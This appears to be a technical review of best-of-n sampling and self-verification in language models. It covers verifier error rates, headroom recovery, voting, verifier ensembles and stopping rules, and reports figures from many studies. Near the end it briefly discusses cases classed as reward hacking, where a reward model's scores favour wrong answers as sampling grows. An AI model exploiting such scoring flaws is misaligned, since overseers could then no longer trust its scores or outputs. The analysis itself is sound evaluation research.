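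Anyone who can compute a best-of-n curve with a yes/no verifier already has a correctness label and a verdict for every answer. They can therefore find f for each question by counting how many wrong answers the verifier accepted, without assuming anything about plateaus. Counting also gives a more precise estimate. The 2,400 runs of best-of-3 that are barely enough to estimate the third point of the curve use about 7,300 answers, and the verdicts on the roughly 5,900 wrong ones would give f to within 0.8 percentage points, at 95% confidence. So for a yes/no verifier, estimating f from the curve makes sense only when somebody else has published the curve without the verdicts. Zhao and colleagues counted a false positive rate of 17% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on hard MATH questions. Nobody could have recovered that rate from their accuracy curves, because the curves average over questions and use graded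 scores.

A rough estimate of f requires far fewer labels. If a verifier accepts 20 of 200 wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for f is about 7% to 15%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating t and f separately, using answers that both humans and the judge have assessed. It also notes that published evaluations usually omit confidence intervals.

The labelled answers need not be a random sample. Zhou and colleagues took eight answers per problem from each model, four correct and four wrong wherever the pool allowed. A balanced sample measures both rates about equally well, even on problems where nearly every answer is wrong. However, precision within such a sample is misleading, because about half the answers are correct whatever the real p is. Zhou and colleagues had 64 labelled answers per problem for estimating p separately.

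Counting accepted wrong answers may not estimate f precisely enough on hard questions, where even a tiny f matters. If a verifier accepts none of 100 wrong answers, f could still be as high as 3%. With t = 0.9 and p = 0.01, the ceiling could then be anywhere from 23% to 100%. Narrowing that range requires testing the verifier on more wrong answers. Where a program can check final answers against a key, this takes no human effort, only compute to generate and judge the answers.

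Reusing error rates measured on a different model's answers is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that sharing one set of labelled answers across several models needs justification. In Iyengar's comparison of 19 reward models, for example, 16 passed wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version at a fixed threshold. When he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. The larger model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong.

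#### Estimates with few or no labels

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Weaver, a method designed to need few labels. It estimates the accuracy of many reward models and language-model judges from how often they agree with each other, and uses labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate the overall share of correct answers.

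For example, suppose half of all answers are correct, and two equally good verifiers each accept half of the answers. If each verifier accepts a fraction t of correct answers and f of incorrect ones, then t + f = 1. If their errors are independent, both accept the same answer with probability (t² + f²)/2. If they jointly accept 41% of answers, then t² + f² = 0.82, so t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 (or the reverse, if the verifiers are worse than chance).

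These equations assume that the verifiers make independent mistakes. Two identical verifiers would jointly accept 50% of answers, and the equations would give t = 1 and f = 0, however bad the verifiers were. Running the same model twice and measuring how often it agrees with itself therefore can't reveal a self-verifier's error rates. Different models also share some mistakes. In the data that Saad-Falcon and colleagues released, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

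Yano and colleagues estimate, without labels, when further sampling should start to do harm. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to a reward model's scores for the answers, treat the higher one as the correct answers, and calculate the estimate from the two spreads. The method provides no way to check its central assumption that the higher distribution represents correct answers. If a question attracts two kinds of wrong answer and the reward model scores one kind higher, the fit looks equally good, and the method counts the higher-scoring wrong answers as correct.

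#### Labelling the top of the ranking

For a graded verifier and a large n, the overall false positive rate doesn't determine accuracy. All three verifiers in the table had a rate of 10%, but their accuracy limits ranged from 0 to 100%. Labeling the highest-scoring answers is more useful. Gui and colleagues compare the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers to each question with the accuracy of all its answers. If the top answers are correct less often than average, accuracy may fall at large n even if the verifier ranks well overall.

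A test of this used 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each MATH-500 problem, with separately trained reward models as verifiers. When one of them, Tulu, was given both the problem and the answer, its top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average, and best-of-n accuracy showed no statistically clear decline. When Tulu was given only the answer, its top-scoring 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average, and best-of-n accuracy peaked at n = 4 before falling 6 points by n = 256.

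The top 1% is two or three answers per problem, so checking it by hand would mean labeling about 1,300 of the 128,000 answers, plus a random sample to estimate the average. In a wider test on pools of 32 answers, the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers on one half of the data predicted where limiting n would help on the other half. The usual measure, how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one, predicted this about equally well. But with only 32 answers per question, neither measure was tested on the rare high scores that decide the outcome at n = 1,000.

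## How much of a model's judgment selection recovers

A model has a *judgment advantage* on a question if it often answers wrongly but scores its correct answers above its wrong ones more often than chance would. For a yes/no verifier, this means t is greater than f. Selection can then use some of the information in the scores to improve on the accuracy of a single answer.

This idea is narrower than the common claim that verifying is easier than generating, which people sometimes support by comparing the accuracy of a model's verdicts with the accuracy of its answers. Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time, and 60% of its verdicts on those answers are right. A judge that rejected every answer would be right 70% of the time. The model could even be more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one, since accepting 20% of correct answers and 23% of wrong ones also gives 60%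 accuracy.

In 2025, *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* tested several open and commercial models and found that they were not reliably better at choosing among their earlier answers than at answering in the first place.

### Measures that can disagree

The most direct measure is the share of headroom that selection recovers:

$$\frac{A_n - p}{\text{pass@}n - p}$$

Oracle-gap recovery is 0 if selection does no better than a single sample and 1 if selection always finds a correct answer when the samples include one. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) use this name in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*.

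Song and colleagues measure the *generation-verification gap* by filtering a model's answers by its own scores and subtracting the accuracy of all the answers from the accuracy of those that remain. With yes/no verdicts, the gap on one question is P − p, which is Lu and colleagues' verifier gain. The two measures differ over a whole benchmark because Song and colleagues average over questions, while Lu and colleagues pool all the accepted answers.

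The *relative* gap divides each question's gap by the question's distance from perfect accuracy, then averages the results. For one question, it is (P − p)/(1 − p). With unlimited samples, the headroom on a solvable question is also 1 − p, so the relative gap for that question equals the share of headroom recovered.

A small example shows how far these measures can diverge. A weaker and a stronger model each write ten answers to the same two questions and judge them with yes/no verdicts:

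| | Correct answers | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, question 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Weaker model, question 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Stronger model, question 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Stronger model, question 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 75% |

If further samples follow the same proportions, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Weaker model | Stronger model |
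|---|---|---|
| Verifier gain, accepted answers pooled | 30.0 points | 13.2 points |
| Generation-verification gap | 24.2 points | 12.5 points |
| Relative gap | 42% | 69% |
| Headroom recovered with 4 samples | 63% | 52% |
| Headroom recovered with 64 samples | 35% | 50% |

The weaker model gains more accuracy in absolute terms because it has more wrong answers to remove, but the stronger model, which starts closer to 100%, closes a larger share of its remaining gap.

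The weaker model recovers a larger share of the headroom than the stronger one at n = 4, but a smaller share at n = 64. With four samples, the weaker model rarely produces a correct answer to question 2, so the question adds little headroom. With 64 samples, it almost always produces at least one, but three quarters of the answers it accepts are still wrong. The share of headroom recovered therefore means little without the number of samples.

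Which of two real models ranks higher can also depend on whether the gap is absolute or relative. On GSM8K with written yes/no verdicts, Song and colleagues measured a gap of 4.1 points for Qwen-1.5-7B and 3.6 points for Qwen-1.5-72B, but the 72B model had the larger relative gap, at 22% compared with 14%.

At n = 2, the share recovered on one question is 2 × AUROC − 1, regardless of p. Results from Sunkaraneni and colleagues on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, provide a check on this formula. Qwen2.5-1.5B generated the answers, and a separate model, Qwen3-1.7B, compared them in pairs. It picked the correct answer 88% of the time, counting ties as half, which predicts a recovery of 76% at n = 2. The measured recovery was 77%.

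### Results with newer models

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain (2026) had two commercial models choose among eight of their own answers to each of 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems and picked a correct one on 41.9%, recovering 36% of its headroom. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its headroom.

These percentages rest on few problems. GPT-5.4-mini generated a correct answer on 47 problems and selected one on 36 of them. A recovery of 36% implies a pass@1 of about 35%, or 30 problems, so selection gained about 6 problems of a possible 17. Even treated as a simple proportion, 6 out of 17 has a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 62%, so the difference between 36% and 43% could easily be due to chance.

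Jain also found that the stronger generator had the larger absolute gap between coverage and selected accuracy, and concluded that the gap widens with capability. But two models from different developers can't establish a trend. The gap can also widen because a model has more headroom. For example, a model that recovers 36% of 20 points of headroom leaves a gap of 12.8 points, while one that recovers 43% of 30 points leaves a gap of 17.1 points, even though its selection works better.

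Replacing the model's own judgment with a stronger verifier from another family raised accuracy by 3.5 points (three problems), while a weaker verifier lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems). Song and colleagues found the same trend with more data. When they held the generator fixed, the gap grew with the verifier's pretraining compute.

Recovery was much higher in a test on software repair. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano write eight patches for each of the 500 issues in SWE-Bench Verified. They dropped any patch that got no approval in five yes/no checks. GPT-5.4 nano then compared the remaining patches in pairs, in both orders, and a patch won only if the model preferred it both times. The table compares this result with those of Jain and of Zhao and colleagues, converted to the same measure.

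| Model | Benchmark | n | Single sample | Selected | Coverage | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | MATH | 200 | 85.2% | 93.4% | 99.0% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | LiveBench Math | 200 | 52.0% | 67.5% | 82.0% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | LiveBench Reasoning | 200 | 45.0% | 69.3% | 97.9% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | AIME | 8 | about 35% | 41.9% | 54.7% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | SWE-Bench Verified | 8 | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |

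The tasks, sample sizes and checking procedures all differ, so the table can't rank the models' judgment. It does show that 36% is not a general limit for self-selection. On SWE-Bench, selection was no longer the main obstacle, because 105 of the 118 issues that remained unsolved had no correct patch among the eight.

The 78% may be slightly too high, because it is the best of ten variants of the procedure tested on the same issues. A plain knockout tournament recovered 63%. The baseline also comes from a separate run, and using the average accuracy of the eight patches (68.4%) instead would lower the recovery to about 75%.

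The baseline can matter much more when the headroom is small. In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B compared patches from its own pool, with and without access to the code repository. Access raised accuracy from 67.0% to 69.6%, and Sunkaraneni and colleagues report that recovery rose from 24% to 40%. Those shares imply a single-sample accuracy of about 63%, but elsewhere the paper gives the pool's average as 66.4%. With that baseline, recovery would rise from 5% to 25%, though the 2.6-point gain in accuracy would be the same.

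Selection can also lower accuracy. On CommonGen, where the task is to write a sentence containing a given set of words, using language-model comparisons to choose among five answers from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between what the comparisons favoured and the requirement to include every word. Yes/no checks alone left the success rate almost unchanged, at 80.7%.

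### Base models and pretraining compute

Song and colleagues ran the broadest earlier study of self-verification in base models, which have no training after pretraining. They drew 128 answers per question on GSM8K and MATH from Qwen, Llama and Yi models, and compared three kinds of check: the probability of "Correct", a written verdict or grade, and a knockout tournament.

With some of these methods, such as written grades from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute. They found no similar trend in the absolute gap. The relation between the relative gap and compute disappeared for two of the three families of chat models they tested, Qwen-1.5-Chat and Qwen-2.5-Instruct.

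A rising relative gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model judges better. For a yes/no verifier on one question,

$$\frac{P-p}{1-p} = \frac{p(t-f)}{s}$$

and the right-hand side increases with p if t and f stay the same and t is larger. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the relative gap is 62% on a question with p = 0.2 and 86% on one with p = 0.8. Larger models answer more questions correctly, so their relative gap could grow even if their judgment stayed the same.

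The experiments with separate verifiers are better evidence that judgment improves. The gap grew with the verifier's pretraining compute when the generator was fixed, and shrank as the generator's compute increased when the verifier was fixed. Song and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to strong generators making subtler errors, although a generator that is already accurate also has less room for improvement.

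Song and colleagues report that several small models, including Llama-2-7B and the half-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2, gained nothing with nearly all methods. In their detailed results, however, Qwen-2-0.5B gained 4.6 points on GSM8K when they kept the answers to each question that it rated most likely to be "Correct", compared with only 0.2 points when they used its written yes/no verdicts. A model that cannot write a useful critique may still assign informative probabilities.

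Training can also transfer the gain from selection to the model's single answers. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models themselves had accepted. Within two or three rounds, the further gain from selection was close to zero at every model size. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, probably because the models now gave some wrong answers more consistently. Filtering with the answer key instead of the model's verdicts avoided the drop at large k.

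Training a model's judgment directly can also improve its answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* found that training a model only to check solutions made it about as accurate at solving problems as training it to solve them. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the resulting solutions were also about 40% shorter. This suggests that solving and checking rely on some of the same capabilities, and that a change in either can change the gap between them.

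### When judgment adds little to the samples

Part of the headroom can be recovered without any judgment, because the samples show which answers the model gives most often. In the MATH-500 data that Bay and Yearick analysed, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. Majority voting still reached 45% accuracy, because wrong answers are often scattered, so a correct answer can be the most common one with far less than half the votes.

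A majority vote is often the better baseline for measuring what judgment adds. In the GSM-Plus experiment, single answers were right 49.1% of the time, an eight-way vote 66.9%, and the answer selected by pairwise comparison 75.5%, with coverage at 83.6%. Selection recovered 77% of the gap between single-answer accuracy and coverage, but voting alone recovered 52%. The separate judge closed about half of the gap that remained after voting.

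Selecting among samples from strong reasoning models may improve little on majority voting. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, drew 16 answers to each of 150 competition questions from three open reasoning models. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and coverage was 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, a correct answer was present in only 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), so even a perfect judge could have corrected fewer than half of the wrong votes.

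The same model then solved each question eight more times, and the voted answer was replaced if at least five of the new answers agreed on a different one. This rarely changed the voted answer, and requiring seven to agree never did. We would expect this, since the new answers were just more samples from the same model. The result is little evidence of whether checking the answers for errors would have helped.

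Likelihoods are another source of information that costs no separate check. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had small open models choose an option in multiple-choice questions and then estimate whether the choice was correct. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the table compares the AUROC of this self-check with that of two confidence scores based on the probability of the option's text:

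| Benchmark | Self-check | Average log-probability per token | Total log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.886 | 0.555 | 0.753 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.667 | 0.593 | 0.742 |

The self-check added information on the science questions, but on the misconception questions it predicted correctness less well than the total log-probability did. With TinyLlama-1.1B, its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.36, so wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. A model that has learned a misconception may give the false answer a high probability and then judge it correct.

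These figures don't translate directly into best-of-n gains. Phalod scored one answer per question, so the AUROC is pooled across questions and may partly reflect recognising easy ones. Using total log-probability also sometimes changed which option was selected, so the AUROC for that score covers a somewhat different set of answers.

#### Facts and rules

Song and colleagues found gaps below one percentage point on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, even though Qwen-2-72B answered 41% correctly. They conclude that verification adds nothing because a model either learned the fact or didn't. But they tested only the probability of "Correct", the method that was least stable on mathematics.

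Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to judge statements of these facts before they could recall the answers, and they retained judgment better than recall when training moved on to other facts. With enough training on a fact, the gap between the two abilities usually closed.

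GPT-5.4 showed a similar difference on real facts. It was right 50% of the time when asked for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and 12% of altered ones. If those rates held for its own answers to a question with p = 0.5, precision would be 87%.

The actual gain would probably be much smaller, for two reasons. First, the researchers supplied the altered scores, and a model's own errors are likely to seem more plausible to it. Gemma 3 27B, for example, accepted 68% of its own wrong trivia answers, and an f that high would reduce precision here to 54%. Second, an average accuracy of 50% may combine games that GPT-5.4 always gets right with games it never gets right, and selection can't improve accuracy on either kind, however good the verdicts are. Davidson and colleagues did not test best-of-n.

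In another case from their experiments, sampling carried more information than judgment. After training on a changed fact, models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and the new one when checking. Verification therefore couldn't tell the two answers apart, even though the models already gave the new one when sampled.

Tasks with explicit rules can offer much larger gains, but only to models that can apply the rules. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2-72B answered correctly 8.8% of the time, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17.0 points. The 0.5-, 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained essentially nothing. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also found that gains differed between tasks when language-model judges chose among five answers from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 99.0% on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle whose solutions a program can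 check, but by only 1.0 point on SocialIQA, a test of social common sense.

### What selection shows about knowledge

When a model does better by selecting among its own answers than by giving a single sample, and the verifier had no extra evidence, its outputs contained usable information that single answers left unused. When Qwen3.6-27B chose better patches after gaining access to the repository, for example, some of the improvement came from the code it could now read. The information need not come from the verifier's verdicts, since a gain that only matches majority voting could come from how often each answer appears.

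A gain from selection does not show that the model had already stored the correct verdict. The model can work out something new during a long check, just as it can during a second attempt at a problem. "Usable information" is therefore a safer description than "hidden knowledge" when the check involves substantial reasoning.

A plateau is weak evidence that a model has no further ability to judge, partly because the result depends on how researchers elicit the judgment. On GSM8K, keeping the answers to which Qwen-1.5-14B gave the highest probability of "Correct" lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. Using the same model's written yes/no verdicts raised accuracy by 1.8 points, and a knockout tournament raised it by 3.2 points.

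Tied scores can also hide a model's judgment. On GSM-Plus, Qwen3-1.7B recovered about 54% of the headroom at n = 2 when it judged each answer separately, but only 40% at n = 8, as the share of questions with a tie for the top score rose from 56% to 93%. When it compared the same answers in pairs, recovery stayed between 77% and 80%, so it could still distinguish answers that its yes/no scores left tied. A few overrated wrong answers can also limit accuracy at large n, as the ROC analysis showed, even if the verifier ranks nearly all other answers well.

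Some of a model's information about correctness may not appear in any of its answers or verdicts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) had three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer about 1,700 factual questions 1,000 times each. They measured knowledge as the share of correct–wrong answer pairs in which a score ranks the correct answer higher, which is close to AUROC. They compared P(True) and the probability of the answer's text with the score from a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations.

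The probe ranked answers better than either outward score for all three models, by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for the Gemma model. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy by 12% compared with always taking the most probable next token.

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Coverage on those questions was zero, so no best-of-n curve could measure that knowledge. However, the probe was trained on labelled answers to other questions, so its results don't show that the model could have used the same information without help. Some correct answers may also have ranked first by luck, particularly where the samples contained few distinct wrong answers.

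Headroom that selection fails to recover is also easy to overinterpret. If a model guesses at random on four-option questions, pass@1 is 25% and pass@8 is 90%, which leaves 65 points of headroom. The model has no information about which answers are correct, so its judgment cannot recover any of that headroom.

A high success rate doesn't imply that a judge can tell correct answers from wrong ones. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a task in which every option but one is correct and the judge has no information about which one is wrong. Drawing more samples makes a correct answer almost certain to appear, but it doesn't give the judge that information.

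Real headroom is probably a mixture of lucky guesses, correct answers the model could recognise with a better check, and correct answers only a more capable judge could recognise. In Jain's study, a stronger verifier recovered three extra AIME problems, so some of the missed answers were recognisable, though possibly not by the model that wrote them.

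## Ways to raise the limit

With a yes/no verifier, the accuracy ceiling on a question depends only on p and the ratio t/f. Doubling both t and f doesn't change the ceiling, but accuracy reaches it in fewer samples. With graded scores, the ceiling moves only if different answers reach the top of the ranking. Comparing answers in pairs can change which answers rank highest, as can using a verifier from another model family or a stronger outside verifier, like the one that recovered three AIME problems for Jain. Other remedies are easier to set up, but several affect only the speed or the price.

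### Asking for more verdicts

A language model that judges the same answer twice may give two different verdicts, so an obvious remedy is to ask many times. Iyengar models this by giving each answer its own acceptance probability q and treating repeated verdicts on that answer as independent. If the verifier judges each wrong answer k times, the variance of the average verdict across wrong answers is

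$$\text{Var}(q) + \frac{E[q(1-q)]}{k}$$

Increasing k shrinks the second term, which is random error, but not the first, which comes from differences between answers. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer 75% of the time, more verdicts only bring that answer's average closer to 0.75.

Taking the majority of k verdicts can make matters worse, because with many verdicts it accepts every answer whose q is above one half. Let t_k and f_k be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of k verdicts accepts. Iyengar proves that k verdicts give a lower ceiling than one verdict exactly when

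$$\frac{f_k}{f_1} > \frac{t_k}{t_1}$$

so a rise in false acceptances does harm only if true acceptances grow by a smaller factor.

He illustrates this with a question where p = 0.4. The verifier accepts 60% of the wrong answers with probability 0.75 and the other 40% with probability 0.05. In case A, it always accepts 90% of the correct answers and never accepts the rest. In case B, it accepts every correct answer with probability 0.6. The row for nine verdicts follows from the same assumptions.

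| Verdicts per answer | Wrong accepted | Correct accepted, A | Ceiling, A | Correct accepted, B | Ceiling, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 90% | 56% | 60% | 46% |
| 9 | 57% | 90% | 51% | 73% | 46% |
| Unlimited | 60% | 90% | 50% | 100% | 53% |

In case A, the extra verdicts help only the wrong answers. In case B, they eventually help correct answers more than wrong ones, but nine verdicts are too few to make a visible difference.

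Keeping the average verdict as a graded score, as Zhao and colleagues did, gives very different limits. With unlimited verdicts, most correct answers in case A average 1 and no wrong answer averages more than 0.75, so best-of-n accuracy approaches 100%. In case B, the correct answers average 0.6 and most wrong answers average 0.75, so accuracy approaches zero. Averaging can therefore raise the limit a long way, but only if the answers the verifier accepts most consistently are correct.

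Iyengar tested majority votes on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with each verdict coming from one of eight separate language-model judges picked at random. On MATH-500, going from one verdict to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the condition for harm holds in the pooled data. The ceiling calculated for each question fell on 61% of them, but the average of these ceilings hardly changed (71.8% with one verdict and 71.7% with nine). Accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

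Nine verdicts achieved so little because the judges made many of the same errors. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The judges' disagreements were more useful on GPQA, where nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, raised the ceiling on 86% of questions and lifted the average ceiling from 56.9% to 63.8%. A model that repeats its own verdict would presumably gain less, since all its verdicts come from the same source.

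### Requiring every check to pass

A system can also use repetition more strictly, returning an answer only if it passes all k checks. If the checks made independent errors, each would multiply the odds that a surviving answer is correct by the same factor, and precision would rapidly approach 100%. Han (2026) shows in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that when checks share errors, each adds less than the one before, because the wrong answers that survive the first few checks are disproportionately the ones most likely to pass the next.

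In Han's first example, half of the answers are correct and every correct answer passes. A check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, five checks would give a precision of 99.8%. With the correlation, the precision is 95.3%, so assuming independence understates the error rate by a factor of about 20. Ten checks raise the precision to 98.2%.

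If the verifier accepts some wrong answers every time, chaining has a hard ceiling. With b as the share of wrong answers in this blind spot, and with all correct answers passing, precision can't exceed

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)b}$$

For b = 5%, the ceiling is 83% on a question with p = 0.2 and 17% on one with p = 0.01.

Chaining can also lower precision, because real verifiers reject some correct answers. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, but few correct answers pass almost every time. Precision rises from 69% with one check to a peak of 79% with five, then falls to 62% with twenty and tends to zero as the chain grows. Only 18% of correct answers pass all five checks, so a rejection sampler would need about nine draws on average, instead of two with one check.

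All of this is theory and simulation, but Han proposes measuring the correlation on a real verifier by collecting the generator's own wrong answers and having the verifier judge each one at least twice. Two verdicts per answer are enough to estimate the correlation, but not to find the ceiling. One simulation compared two versions of a verifier, one that always accepted a tenth of the wrong answers and one that accepted that tenth 97% of the time. Their ceilings were 91% and 100%, yet they looked nearly identical with five verdicts per answer, and telling them apart took 50.

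### Combining different verifiers

Combining different models is a more promising way to raise the limit, because they share fewer mistakes than copies of the same model do. The largest gain comes from Weaver, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues built from 33 reward models and language-model judges with up to 72 billion parameters each. Weaver converts every score to a yes or no, drops the least useful verifiers, and weights the rest by their estimated accuracy, which it infers mainly from how often the verifiers agree with each other.

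Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on four benchmarks: MATH-500, GPQA Diamond (a harder subset of GPQA) and two sets of questions based on MMLU. The last column of the table shows the average across all four.

| Selection method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
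| Self-verification | 78.1% | 43.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten leading reward models, equal weights | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

(The paper prints an average of 66.9% for self-verification, but its four benchmark scores average 68.2%.)

Weaver recovered about 82% of the headroom, and majority voting recovered 16%. Self-verification recovered none, although Zhao and colleagues reported gains from it for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

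Having many verifiers isn't enough, since an equal-weight average of ten leading reward models did worse than voting. Individual verifiers' success rates differed by as much as 37.5 points, and including bad ones makes the good ones count for less. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues set the weights using the answer key for the whole test set, accuracy was up to 11.2 points higher than with equal weights. Learning these weights from labels for 1% of the data reduced accuracy by 20.1% on average, so Weaver relies on agreement among the verifiers instead. Adding verifiers in order of accuracy, up to 15, gained at most 8.5% over the best one alone. The gains shrank as more were added, which the paper attributes to shared biases on hard examples.

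Weaver's gains are likely to be smaller elsewhere. Weaver assumes that judges make independent errors, and the wrong MATH-500 answers that six of eight judges accept violate that assumption. One variant in the paper sorts questions by their observed share of correct answers before fitting the weights. That step needs the answer key, so its benefit wouldn't carry over to new questions. Iyengar found that picking the answer with the highest Weaver score did worse than a single judge call on a larger set of GPQA questions, with answers from an earlier Llama model.

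Scoring 100 answers with the whole ensemble takes over 30 times as much compute as generating them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores. On GPQA Diamond, this model kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy and added only 0.57% to the compute used for generation. It was trained on 80% of the benchmark's questions and tested on the other 20%, so it is specialized for that kind of question.

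### Training a model to check itself

Training can directly target the self-verifier's error rates. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled them right or wrong by comparing their final answers with the answer key. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models only for judging their own solutions correctly. Each training batch held equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that always gave the same verdict would be correct only half the time. The comparison models were trained for the same number of steps, 1,000, to solve the problems instead.

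The study measured general checking ability on solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The figures are the percentage of verdicts that were right:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Verification training clearly helped the smallest model, but for the largest, ordinary training on problems did almost as well. We can't tell from the table how much the limit changed, because the accuracy of the verdicts doesn't determine t/f.

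The only direct test of selection used the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 32 answers per question. After training, adding the model's self-verification scores to a majority vote raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH-500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, which is one more problem out of 30, and accuracy on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, did not change. Before training, adding the scores made almost no difference on three of the benchmarks and lowered accuracy on Minerva by 3.6 points. Training therefore made self-verification slightly useful, at least in a very small model. It also raised single-sample accuracy, which accounts for part of the final result.

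### Adding up scores instead of taking the highest

Combining votes with scores can change the limit even if the verifier stays the same. The usual method adds up the scores of samples that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. With yes/no verdicts, this means counting only the samples the verifier accepts as votes.

Suppose 20% of samples give the correct answer, 30% give the same wrong answer, and the other 50% are spread over many wrong answers. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct samples, 50% of those with the common wrong answer, and 10% of the rest. With a large enough n, a majority vote over all samples almost always picks the common wrong answer, because 30% beats 20%. Picking an accepted sample at random gives the correct answer about 47% of the time. A majority vote among the accepted samples almost always picks the correct answer, because 18% of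 all samples are correct and accepted, while 15% have the common wrong answer and are accepted.

If the verifier accepted 70% of the samples with the common wrong answer instead, the filtered vote would always be wrong, while a random accepted sample would still be right 41% of the time. Adding up scores therefore makes the accuracy limit on each question either 0% or 100%, rather than something in between. This method works when correct samples agree with one another and wrong ones don't, and it needs final answers that a program can match.

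A score-weighted vote also protects against a rare, overrated answer, because one high score can't outweigh hundreds of moderate ones. But it also loses the rare correct answers that make a large pool useful. In the AIME problem about triples, the 124 solutions with the most common wrong answer would have outweighed the one correct solution even if their average score had been 0.01.

### Stopping before the scores mislead

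A selector can stop sampling early where a large n lowers accuracy because a few wrong answers outscore all the correct ones. Yano and colleagues based a stopping rule on their label-free estimate of the turnover scale n*, which they compute by fitting one distribution to the higher scores and another to the lower scores. After at least 32 samples, the selector stops if the lower distribution has the larger spread and the estimated n* is no more than the number of samples drawn so far. It then returns the highest-scoring answer.

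They tested the rule with trained reward models and a budget of 8,192 samples. The "declining cases" are the ones they had classed as reward hacking.

| Reward model | All cases, no stopping | All cases, with stopping | Declining cases, no stopping | Declining cases, with stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
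| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32.0% |

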